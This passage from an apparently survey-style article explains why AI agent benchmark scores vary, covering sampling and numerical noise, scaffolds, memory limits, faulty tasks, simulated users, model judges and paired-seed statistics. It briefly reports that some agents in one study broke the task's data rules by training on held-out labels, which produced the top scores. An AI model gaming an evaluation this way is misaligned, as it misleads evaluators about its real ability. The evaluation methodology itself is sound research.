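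Evaluators who run their own server can get a much stronger guarantee. SGLang's deterministic mode computes random noise from a hash of the seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its own probability. Other requests cannot change the noise, just as they cannot change the keyed draws that Buffalo and colleagues recommend for simulated worlds.

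Even this guarantee covers only the model call. If the scaffold puts today's date into the prompt, or a search tool returns a new page, the input is no longer identical.

### Sixty thousand attempts at the same tasks

Most of these measurements concern single answers, but an agent produces a long series of answers, with tool results in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much an agent's benchmark score varies as a result, using the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests check each repair.

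The study covered three open models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Each model ran with two scaffolds. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, and R2E-Gym is more elaborate. Each combination of model and scaffold ran ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0. The 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories containing 1.88 million tool calls.

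The best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Four of the 12 illustrate the range:

| Agent | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 28.8%, 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 points | 18.2%, 21.4% |
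| Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 21.4%, 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points | 19.8%, 25.2% |

A developer who ran Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym once before and once after a useless change to the prompt could have seen a five-point improvement. Many papers report gains of two or three points from a single run, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that such gains may be just noise.

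Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any configuration. It was higher in some, such as Qwen3-32B with nano-agent (1.2 points instead of 0.7), but ten runs are too few to establish a real increase. The similar figures suggest that the final spread depends little on whether a random draw or a rounding error made two trajectories split. If so, deterministic kernels would not make scores steadier for an evaluator who samples with fresh seeds, although they would make individual runs repeatable.

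Greedy decoding (temperature 0) also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with nano-agent by 11 points, while Devstral-2 with the same scaffold scored almost the same at both temperature settings (63.5% and 63.8%). An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatable results may therefore still get runs that vary, from an agent that performs much worse than the one people would use.

Results on individual tasks varied far more than the overall scores, because good and bad luck partly cancel over 500 tasks. With R2E-Gym at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. So on more than a third of the tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

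### How one phrase led to a different result

Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. Across the models they examined, the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. Greedy decoding delayed the difference only slightly relative to the length of the trajectory. An early difference doesn't always matter, because two runs may express the same plan in different words.

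In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B with nano-agent at temperature 0 had opposite outcomes after a small difference in wording. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Paginator divides long lists into pages, and the new method would let programs loop over those pages directly. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

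In the first run, the agent searched only the file where it assumed the class was. In the second, it searched the whole directory and examined more of the code. The agent had chosen the right file in the first run, but it failed the task because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second run, it put the method in the right place and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the early difference cascaded into the later ones. That is plausible, but one pair of runs cannot prove it, because the many choices made after the 94th token could also have caused the later differences. A proper test would need repeated continuations from each wording, like those of Canale and Soulis. Bjarnason and colleagues also did not test what happens when a scaffold compacts a long conversation, since both of their scaffolds kept the full text. Compaction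 might well add to the variation, because the model generates the summary too.

### Newer models

The models in that study are weak by the standards of late 2026, and better ones might be steadier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested models from September 2026 on a single task, repeated many times. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and can run up to 40 experiments to improve the program. The score is the chance that the final program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148.

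The main experiment combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six agents 52 times. The agents' averages differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent, 0.0107. If two agents with the same model were compared using only three runs each, the one with the lower true average would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair.

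This variation came almost entirely from the programs the agents wrote. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained submitted programs from scratch, scores changed by only about 0.0002, and the limited number of test flights added an error of about 0.0005.

With the same three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 scored an average of 0.0091 higher than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. But runs varied enough that Flash would have won 28% of comparisons between single runs of each model.

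A more serious difference between runs was whether they followed the task's data rules. In 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment, the final program broke these rules, for example by training on labelled flights that the agent was supposed to use only for checking its work. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. The averages and standard deviations above leave them out, but someone who ran an agent several times and kept the best result could easily have picked one of them.

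The experiment cannot separate the effects of sampling, rounding and changes at the provider. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the scaffold versions and model names, but they could not tell which build of a model they were using. Their results also cover only one task, and even there the spread between runs depended on the test data. It halved when they scored the same programs on flights from the following year.

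An early difference between two runs has more time to grow in a long task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tests agents on 106 professional tasks in 23 real business applications, and most of the tasks take more than 100 steps. The benchmark locks the software versions and restores the same starting data before each task, so most of the difference between two runs must come from the agent or from the language model that grades some of the work. An agent with a 99% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each step would have a 37% chance of following the same path for 100 steps and a 13% chance for 200.

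SaaS-Bench counts a task as resolved only if every check passes, so a single mistake can fail the whole task. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved four tasks (3.8%) and GPT-5.5 resolved two (1.9%), but their partial-credit scores were almost equal, at 43.9 and 43.8. A second run could plausibly reverse a lead of two tasks.

### How much the rounding matters

Numerical noise may deserve less attention than it gets. Fu and colleagues repeated each of their test questions 50 times on four kinds of chip, with other questions in the same batch, and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The noise was similar for all the models and chips. Fu and colleagues therefore think that differences in benchmark performance come mostly from the models themselves, especially from how concentrated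 their token probabilities are and how long their answers are.

Noise matters less when the gap between agents is large. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview, and no plausible amount of noise would reverse that order. Averaging also reduces the effect of noise. When Yuan and colleagues averaged results over four sampled answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation between hardware setups was only 0.3 to 0.6 points in bfloat16.

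But most of the steady probabilities that Fu and colleagues recorded belonged to tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. The noise was significant for probabilities between 10% and 90%, where the model could plausibly choose more than one token, and a long trajectory contains many such choices. So noise that is negligible for an average token can still change what an agent does. Developers also often need to detect a gain of two or three points between versions of one agent, which is much harder than telling a strong model from a weak one.

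Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller ones. Their experiments differed in several ways, including the number of GPUs, so evaluators have no good reason to think any particular batch size is safe. They should still record the batch size where they can.

### The case against forcing one answer

Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of identical output. A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and in their view an evaluation that allows one answer per prompt hides most of what it should measure. They distinguish three goals:

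- Bitwise determinism means that every run gives exactly the same output.
- Distributional reproducibility means that different outputs keep appearing with the same frequencies.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning or result stays the same even if the wording changes.

The first corresponds to repeating a run exactly, and the second is what an evaluator needs to repeat a score within its error. Joshi and colleagues would prioritize the second and third. They report that tests with a single deterministic answer underestimated both what models could do and how easily they failed, and that some rare unsafe answers appeared only under repeated sampling with varied prompts.

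If an agent makes a forbidden payment in 2% of its runs at its normal temperature, 50 independently sampled runs have a 64% chance of including at least one. If an evaluator forces the agent to act identically every time, either none or all of 1,000 runs will include a forbidden payment, and neither result shows the true rate. DeepSWE-preview's 11-point drop at temperature 0 is further evidence that greedy decoding can misrepresent an agent's ability.

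This is a strong argument against greedy decoding, but a much weaker one against deterministic kernels, which can be combined with sampling. An evaluator can use batch-invariant kernels and run the agent fifty times at its normal temperature, recording a different sampler seed for each run. The runs will differ, as Joshi and colleagues want. If one contains the forbidden payment, a developer with the same software, hardware and environment can repeat it exactly and study what led to the payment.

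## Differences in scaffold, machine, tools and simulated users

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and still disagree by more than chance can explain, because each gives the model different software, a different machine or a different conversation partner. The average score from *n* runs has three parts:

average score = *a* + *b* + noise

- *a* is the agent's success rate under some reference conditions.
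- *b* is the effect of the conditions in this particular test.
- The noise comes from sampling, rounding and other chance events. If single runs have a standard deviation of *σ*, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*.

Suppose *σ* is 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues saw in some of their software-repair tests, and one team's larger machines add 3 points to its score. The noise in the team's average score has a standard deviation of 0.75 points with four runs and 0.15 with 100. More runs don't remove the extra 3 points, so they only make the team more confident in a score that other teams will not get.

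Subtracting one agent's score from another's removes *b* only if their shared conditions affect both agents equally, which they often don't.

An evaluator can sometimes turn a systematic difference into noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, though Anthropic did not measure the effect. If agent A always runs in the morning and agent B in the evening, one has an advantage in every run. If the evaluator mixes their runs at random over several days, the advantage averages out.

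### Scaffolds that suit one model better than another

The scaffold affects every step of an episode, including how the model must write a tool call and what happens after an error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine models and nine benchmarks, measured this effect by running the same models in specialized scaffolds and in a general-purpose one. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, the specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a set of 50 software-repair tasks, the specialized scaffold did better in 11 of 12. Most of these scores come from single runs, so any one comparison could be luck, but 20 out of 24 would be very unlikely if the scaffolds were equally good.

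The best scaffold also depends on the model. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Using either scaffold for every model would seem fair but would favor one company's models.

A much larger effect appeared when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The leaderboard team checked and published the results in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

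| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.1 beats the newer Opus 4.5 by nine points, but with Claude Code it loses by 36. The results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists only one run for each of these combinations. The test has 45 tasks, so the nine-point gap is four tasks and may be chance, whereas the 36-point gap is 16 tasks. The team suggests, but did not test, that the newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

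Claude Code does not always outperform other scaffolds. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared Claude Code and OpenAI's scaffold Codex with its own default scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Code did not seem to do better with Opus 4.5, nor did Codex with GPT-5. The effect of a scaffold therefore depends on the model, the tasks and the scaffold used for comparison, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

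One response is to run every model in a common scaffold. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, did this for seven benchmarks while keeping each benchmark's own tasks and success rules. Some scores rose and others fell sharply:

| Test | Model | Published score | Score in the common scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
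| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

On the database tasks, the original scaffold required the model to write its actions as plain text, which the program often could not parse. The common scaffold used structured tool calls and avoided most of these failures. On τ-bench, the two models swapped ranks. Zhu and colleagues think that GPT-4o's wordier output delayed its tool calls or broke their format.

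These gaps probably reflect more than the change of scaffold. The published scores come from earlier tests, so the model version and the simulated customer may also have changed. The new setup also limited the number of steps, and nearly a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures across the benchmarks came from reaching that limit. A common scaffold makes the test conditions explicit, but a low score can still result from a poor fit between the model and the scaffold.

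A poor fit between model and scaffold can make an agent look safer. When Zhu and colleagues moved a safety test into their scaffold, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's interactions that counted as safe fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. From the records, it appears that more of its tool calls now worked, including harmful ones that had failed before because of formatting errors.

Which scaffold to use depends on the question. Someone choosing between finished products should test each with the scaffold it comes with. Someone comparing models can test them with both a common scaffold and the one each developer prefers, and check whether the ranking changes. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, did this on Terminal-Bench, 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard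 scaffold.

### Time and memory

Most of that 20-point gap came from the time limits. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as long for each task, the gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. At the normal limits, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. Codex had mainly made the models faster rather than enabling them to solve more tasks.

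Speed is worth measuring, since a user may not want to wait 32 times as long. But a time limit in real minutes also makes the score depend on the provider's servers, which can be slow for reasons unrelated to the agent. Simulations that advance only when the agent acts, such as AutoVend, avoid this problem.

Memory has a less obvious effect. Each Terminal-Bench task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. The system that runs the container guarantees it a certain amount of memory and kills it if its memory use reaches a set limit. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Its system set both the guarantee and the limit to the recommended amount, whereas the leaderboard's provider let containers briefly exceed that amount.

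Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. The strictest setting enforced the recommended resources exactly, and the loosest had no upper limit.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant difference (*p* = 0.40) |
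| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Extra memory, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevents spurious failures. A program may briefly need slightly more than its allowance, and a strict system kills it even if it would have finished normally. Preventing these crashes barely raised the score, because most of the agents whose containers crashed were not on the way to a correct solution.

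Above the threefold limit, extra memory makes some tasks easier. Removing the limit entirely reduced infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, so fewer crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on one another. Some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and on a small machine the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The size of the machine therefore affects which model does better.

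The effect was smaller on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. But a non-significant result does not prove that the choice has no effect, and scores across the moderate settings still differed by almost 2 points. Anthropic therefore advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later used Anthropic's method to set resource limits.

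### Faulty and outdated tasks

Even if two evaluators use identical machines, a test may measure the wrong thing. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had reviewed its tasks and looked for exploits before releasing it, but users soon reported dozens of defects. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks with the help of language models, which gathered bug reports and old trajectories and proposed repairs. Human maintainers decided which repairs to accept. The audit found faults in 28 tasks, some of which had more than one kind:

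- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the test disagreed. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instructions did not mention this.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. Buchanan and colleagues call this task drift.
- In 8 tasks, the environment caused failures, for example because it had too little memory for a correct solution to run reliably.

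The repairs changed some results substantially. When agents had to write a program that works in both C and Python, the share of attempts that passed rose from 5% to 80% after a repair to the test. On a task about fixing a document's layout, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old test had accepted wrong answers.

Between version 2.0 and the repaired version, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 points, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. An agent's score on version 2.0 therefore cannot be used as its score on the repaired version, but broad conclusions about which agents are strong or weak usually still hold.

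The correlation is less reassuring for agents with similar scores. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and gained three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. Most of the faulty tasks were hard, so a repair mainly helps agents that can solve hard tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instead removed the tasks that its audit had flagged. Several leading submissions then moved three or more places, and one rose from 74.7% to 88.4%. Part of such a rise comes from removing difficult tasks, so it is not comparable with the effect of a repair.

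Repairs also involve judgment. If a test requires something the instructions leave out, a maintainer can add it to the instructions or relax the test. Adding it may reveal part of the solution, while relaxing the test keeps the task as hard as its author intended. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test.

Some benchmark faults go unnoticed until agents are good enough to expose them. CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range computed from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Correcting such errors by hand and removing a task whose dataset was no longer online raised the score of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 78% to 95%.

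Language models are useful for finding faults but unreliable as the final check. The automated audit found 71.4% of the tasks for which the Terminal-Bench maintainers accepted repairs, and 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were among them. The cheaper auditing models often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. Rerunning a known correct solution is a better test for drift, because if a solution that used to pass now fails, something in the environment or the test has changed.

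### Live websites and changing interfaces

An agent that searches the live web faces a different environment each day, and no seed can restore an old page. Zhu and colleagues compared live access with a fixed collection of saved pages, using the same scaffold for both:

| Test | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL, web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
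| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and advertisements filled much of the space the model had for reading. These problems could lower the same model's score. The drop also varied widely between models, so it would not cancel out when comparing them.

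Saved pages also introduce a bias. Zhu and colleagues built the collection from the benchmarks' official reference sources, so agents have far fewer irrelevant pages to search through. Part of the improvement must come from this easier search, and they warn against attributing the whole gap to the web's instability. Saved pages are better for comparing agents on equal terms, but only a live test can measure how well an agent copes with today's web, and its results should be reported with the test date.

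The connection to the model can change as well. Kapoor and colleagues list several problems they met while running their evaluations:

- The provider Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day of its release but kept the same name. Tests before and after that day used different models without any visible change.
- With its default settings, the service OpenRouter could send one request to a copy of a model that stored its numbers in 4 bits, and the next request to an 8-bit copy.
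- OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not accept a setting that many scaffolds used to stop the model's output, so those scaffolds failed until their developers changed them.
- Some scaffolds gave no error when a provider refused a request because of a usage limit. The harness then recorded a wrong answer.

An evaluator can specify a provider and model version, and save any version information returned with each reply. The harness should rerun refused requests and count them separately from wrong answers. Infrastructure failures made up about 27% of the original attempts in the Terminal-Bench data that Buchanan and colleagues analyzed. Running a simple scripted agent before and after a long series of tests can reveal changes in the environment, though not in the model.

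### Simulated users

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as returning an order, and the agent must help while following the company's rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The simulated customer adds variance because its wording changes between runs, and bias because the model playing it has tendencies that persist across runs.

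Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured both by changing the user model and keeping GPT-4o as the agent. They ran the 115 retail tasks three times with each user:

| Model playing the user | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
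| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

The largest gap between user models is 8.9 points, about three times its standard error. This is good evidence that the user model matters, though the figure may be too high because it is the largest of six pairwise gaps. If an old agent was tested with Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user and a new one with Sonnet 4.5, a reader could mistake the effect of changing the user model for an improvement in the agent.

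Using the same simulated user for all agents removes most of that problem, but it doesn't make the user realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

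The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once, such as a name, email address and order number, which left the agent less to find out. A person might say only that they needed help with a return. Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those four models followed the task instructions poorly.

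Simulated users can give an average success rate close to the rate with real people and still be far off on individual tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks so that GPT-4o's average success with a simulated user was 50%. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs.

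Task selection may explain some of the first gap. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five selection runs about 17% of the time, so the agent may have failed a few of the apparently impossible tasks by chance. Selection explains the second gap less well, which starts from a middling success rate and goes in the other direction.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated user cannot represent both groups. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

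Outright mistakes by the simulated user are easier to count. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), two reviewers read each conversation and found user errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. These errors made the task impossible in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones. In a new telecom section, where the environment restricts what the user can do, 16% of conversations had user errors and 6% were impossible. If 12% of conversations are impossible, even a perfect agent can average only 88%. If the errors are independent, it will pass the same task four times out of four only 60% of the time. An evaluator who did not check the conversations would wrongly conclude that the agent was unreliable.

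The instructions to the simulated user may matter as much as the choice of model. Two Japanese versions of the benchmark, *J-tau* (2026) and SEATau, give the simulated user different instructions, and the simulated user caused more failures in J-tau. On retail tasks, Kimi K3 scored 49.1% in J-tau and 69.0% in SEATau, while GLM-5.2 scored 81.6% in J-tau and 74.9% in SEATau. The two versions also differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the instructions.

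Simulated users are hard to make more realistic through better instructions. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated user's prompt to make it act more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

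### When a language model plays the backend

The backend is the part of the environment that carries out the agent's requests. In τ-bench it is an ordinary database, so the same request in the same state always has the same effect, and a program can check the final state exactly. The disadvantage is that developers have to write every tool and fill the database with consistent records.

A language model can replace much of that work. Given a description of the tools and the situation, it generates a plausible result for each request and keeps track of what has changed, so developers can build new scenarios by writing text. But the state of the world is then the model's interpretation of the conversation, which can be wrong. After an agent cancels one of a customer's two flights, a database will always show one remaining flight, while a language model might later list both. The model might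 also accept a cancellation with the wrong booking number, so an agent that writes careless requests could pass more often than it would with a real database.

This backend adds variance because its replies can differ between runs even when the agent's requests do not. It adds bias if it regularly accepts certain mistakes or fails to record certain changes. Running more episodes reduces only the variance. To find the bias, a developer can build a real database for a few scenarios, send the same requests to both backends and compare the resulting states. Saving every reply also lets the developer check later whether the agent or the backend made a mistake.

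A mixed design keeps most of the benefits of both an ordinary program and a language model. The program can track balances, stock and bookings, while the model writes only the parts that need natural language, such as an email from a supplier. A misleading email can still affect the agent's decisions, but it cannot directly change the agent's balance.

### Model judges

A language model that grades the finished episode can change the score but not the agent's actions. Some of its errors are random, such as passing a trajectory once and failing it the next time, and others are systematic. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate conversations that people had also rated. It consistently gave higher marks than people did for how human the agent seemed and for whether the user would want to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Averaging many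 of its ratings would reduce the random errors but not these biases.

An evaluator can measure the judge's random error by grading the same saved trajectories several times, since any difference must come from the judge. If the agent's runs contribute a standard deviation of 4 points and the judge independently contributes 3, the total standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. To measure the judge's systematic errors, the evaluator must compare its grades with careful human grades, preferably for every agent in the test, because a judge may give higher grades to one agent's style. If a provider withdraws the judge, the evaluator can use saved trajectories to grade old and new agents with the same replacement.

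Fixed rules avoid the judge's random error, but their verdicts can also differ from people's. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures as successful, and 33% of those it had marked as passes as failures or only partial successes. The participants were not necessarily right, since a customer may be happy with an outcome that breaks the company's rules. Because the database check and the customer's opinion measure different things, reports should specify which one their success rate refers to.

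Graders need testing even when they contain no language model. Buchanan and colleagues also applied their audit to tasks from other benchmarks. People who reviewed the same tasks by hand found one grader whose results changed between runs and another that ran the agent's program twice.

### Settings to report

Small settings can matter as much as the choice of scaffold. By default, Terminus-2 summarizes the conversation when the model has fewer than 8,000 tokens of context left. Buchanan and colleagues raised this threshold to about 131,000 for two models because summarization had sometimes started too late to leave room for another turn. Settings with the same label can also differ between models. Kapoor and colleagues report that "high" reasoning effort meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models in the software they used, while OpenAI does not disclose what "high" means for its models.

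Even a full description cannot guarantee an identical run, especially on a hosted model. It should be enough for another team to repeat the score within its error, or to find out which change prevents this. A report should state:

- the model's exact name and version, the provider, the dates of the test, and the number format if known;
- the temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning effort, output limit and any agent seed;
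- the scaffold's name and version, its prompts and tool descriptions, and its rules for retries, memory and summaries;
- the limits on time, steps, tokens and money, and whether the clock runs while the model is responding;
- the processor, the guaranteed memory, the limit at which the system stops a program, and the number of episodes running at once;
- the versions of the benchmark, the environment and their software libraries, with the list of tasks, the world seeds and any changes to the tasks;
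- whether the agent used live websites or saved copies, with the date of access or a copy of the saved pages;
- the model, version, prompt and sampling settings of every simulated user, competitor and model-run backend;
- the scoring rule, including the judge's model, version, prompt and settings, and how well it agrees with human grades;
- the number of runs, and how many timed out, crashed, met a usage limit or had to be repeated, with the rule for counting them.

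## Comparing agents: shared seeds, repeated runs and error bars

Part of the gap between two agents' scores is due to luck, even when both run under identical, fully documented conditions. An evaluator who can run 80 episodes may remove most of that luck or hardly any of it, depending on how they divide the episodes between different worlds and repeated runs in the same world.

### Three sources of variance

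An agent's score in one run of a seeded world is the sum of four parts:

score = *μ* + *W* + *D* + *ε*

- *μ* is the agent's average over all the worlds the simulation can generate. A comparison of two agents is usually about the gap between their values of *μ*.
- *W* is the world effect, which all agents share. A busy week raises everyone's takings.
- *D* is the agent's own response to that world. An agent that keeps large stocks gains more than others from a busy week.
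- *ε* is run noise, meaning whatever changes when the same agent plays the same world again.

*W*, *D* and *ε* each average to zero over many worlds and runs. The two shopkeepers in the water shop follow fixed rules, so they have no run noise. The bold one finishes 10 coins ahead of the other on seed 7 and 14 behind on seed 14, and the 24-coin difference between the seeds comes entirely from *D*.

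### What pairing cancels

Let *w*, *d* and *e* be the variances of *W*, *D* and *ε*, and suppose they are the same for both agents. Each agent plays *n* worlds, *r* times each. If the agents play different worlds, the variance of each agent's average is (*w* + *d* + *e*/*r*)/*n*. The variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities themselves are subtracted, so the difference between the two averages has this variance:

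independent seeds: 2(*w* + *d* + *e*/*r*)/*n*

With paired seeds, both agents play the same worlds, and the evaluator subtracts one score from the other seed by seed. *W* appears in both scores and cancels:

paired seeds: 2(*d* + *e*/*r*)/*n*

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it measures how far the observed difference typically lies from the true one. Suppose *w* is 400, *d* is 25 and *e* is 100:

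| Design | Runs per agent | Variance of the difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 independent seeds per agent, run once | 10 | 2(400 + 25 + 100)/10 = 105 | 10.2 |
| 10 paired seeds, run once | 10 | 2(25 + 100)/10 = 25 | 5.0 |
| 10 paired seeds, run four times | 40 | 2(25 + 25)/10 = 10 | 3.2 |
| 40 paired seeds, run once | 40 | 2(25 + 100)/40 = 6.25 | 2.5 |

Pairing halves the standard error without extra runs. With independent seeds, the evaluator would need 42 runs per agent instead of 10 to reach a standard error of 5.0.

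The world effect cancels fully only if both agents face the same chance events. Buffalo and colleagues showed that using one generator for the whole simulation does not guarantee this. When the draws differ, part of *W* turns into *D*. The rest of the setup must also match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned comparison that would have given one agent a modified code repository and the other the original. Jarmak rejected the pairing because the agents would have worked on different problems, even though the tasks had the same names.

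### From differences to an interval

In practice the evaluator does not know the three variances and doesn't need them to get a standard error. The spread of the paired differences is enough. Here are invented scores on five seeds:

| Seed | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| 2 | 38 | 35 | 3 |
| 3 | 81 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 5 | 69 | 62 | 7 |

The mean difference is 6 and the differences have a standard deviation of 3.6, so the standard error is 3.6/√5 = 1.6. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean for large samples and 2.78 for five differences, so here it runs from 1.5 to 10.5. If the evaluator repeated the study many times, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and analyzed the same ten scores as two separate groups, the interval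 would run from about −16 to 28, and agent A's lead could appear to be noise.

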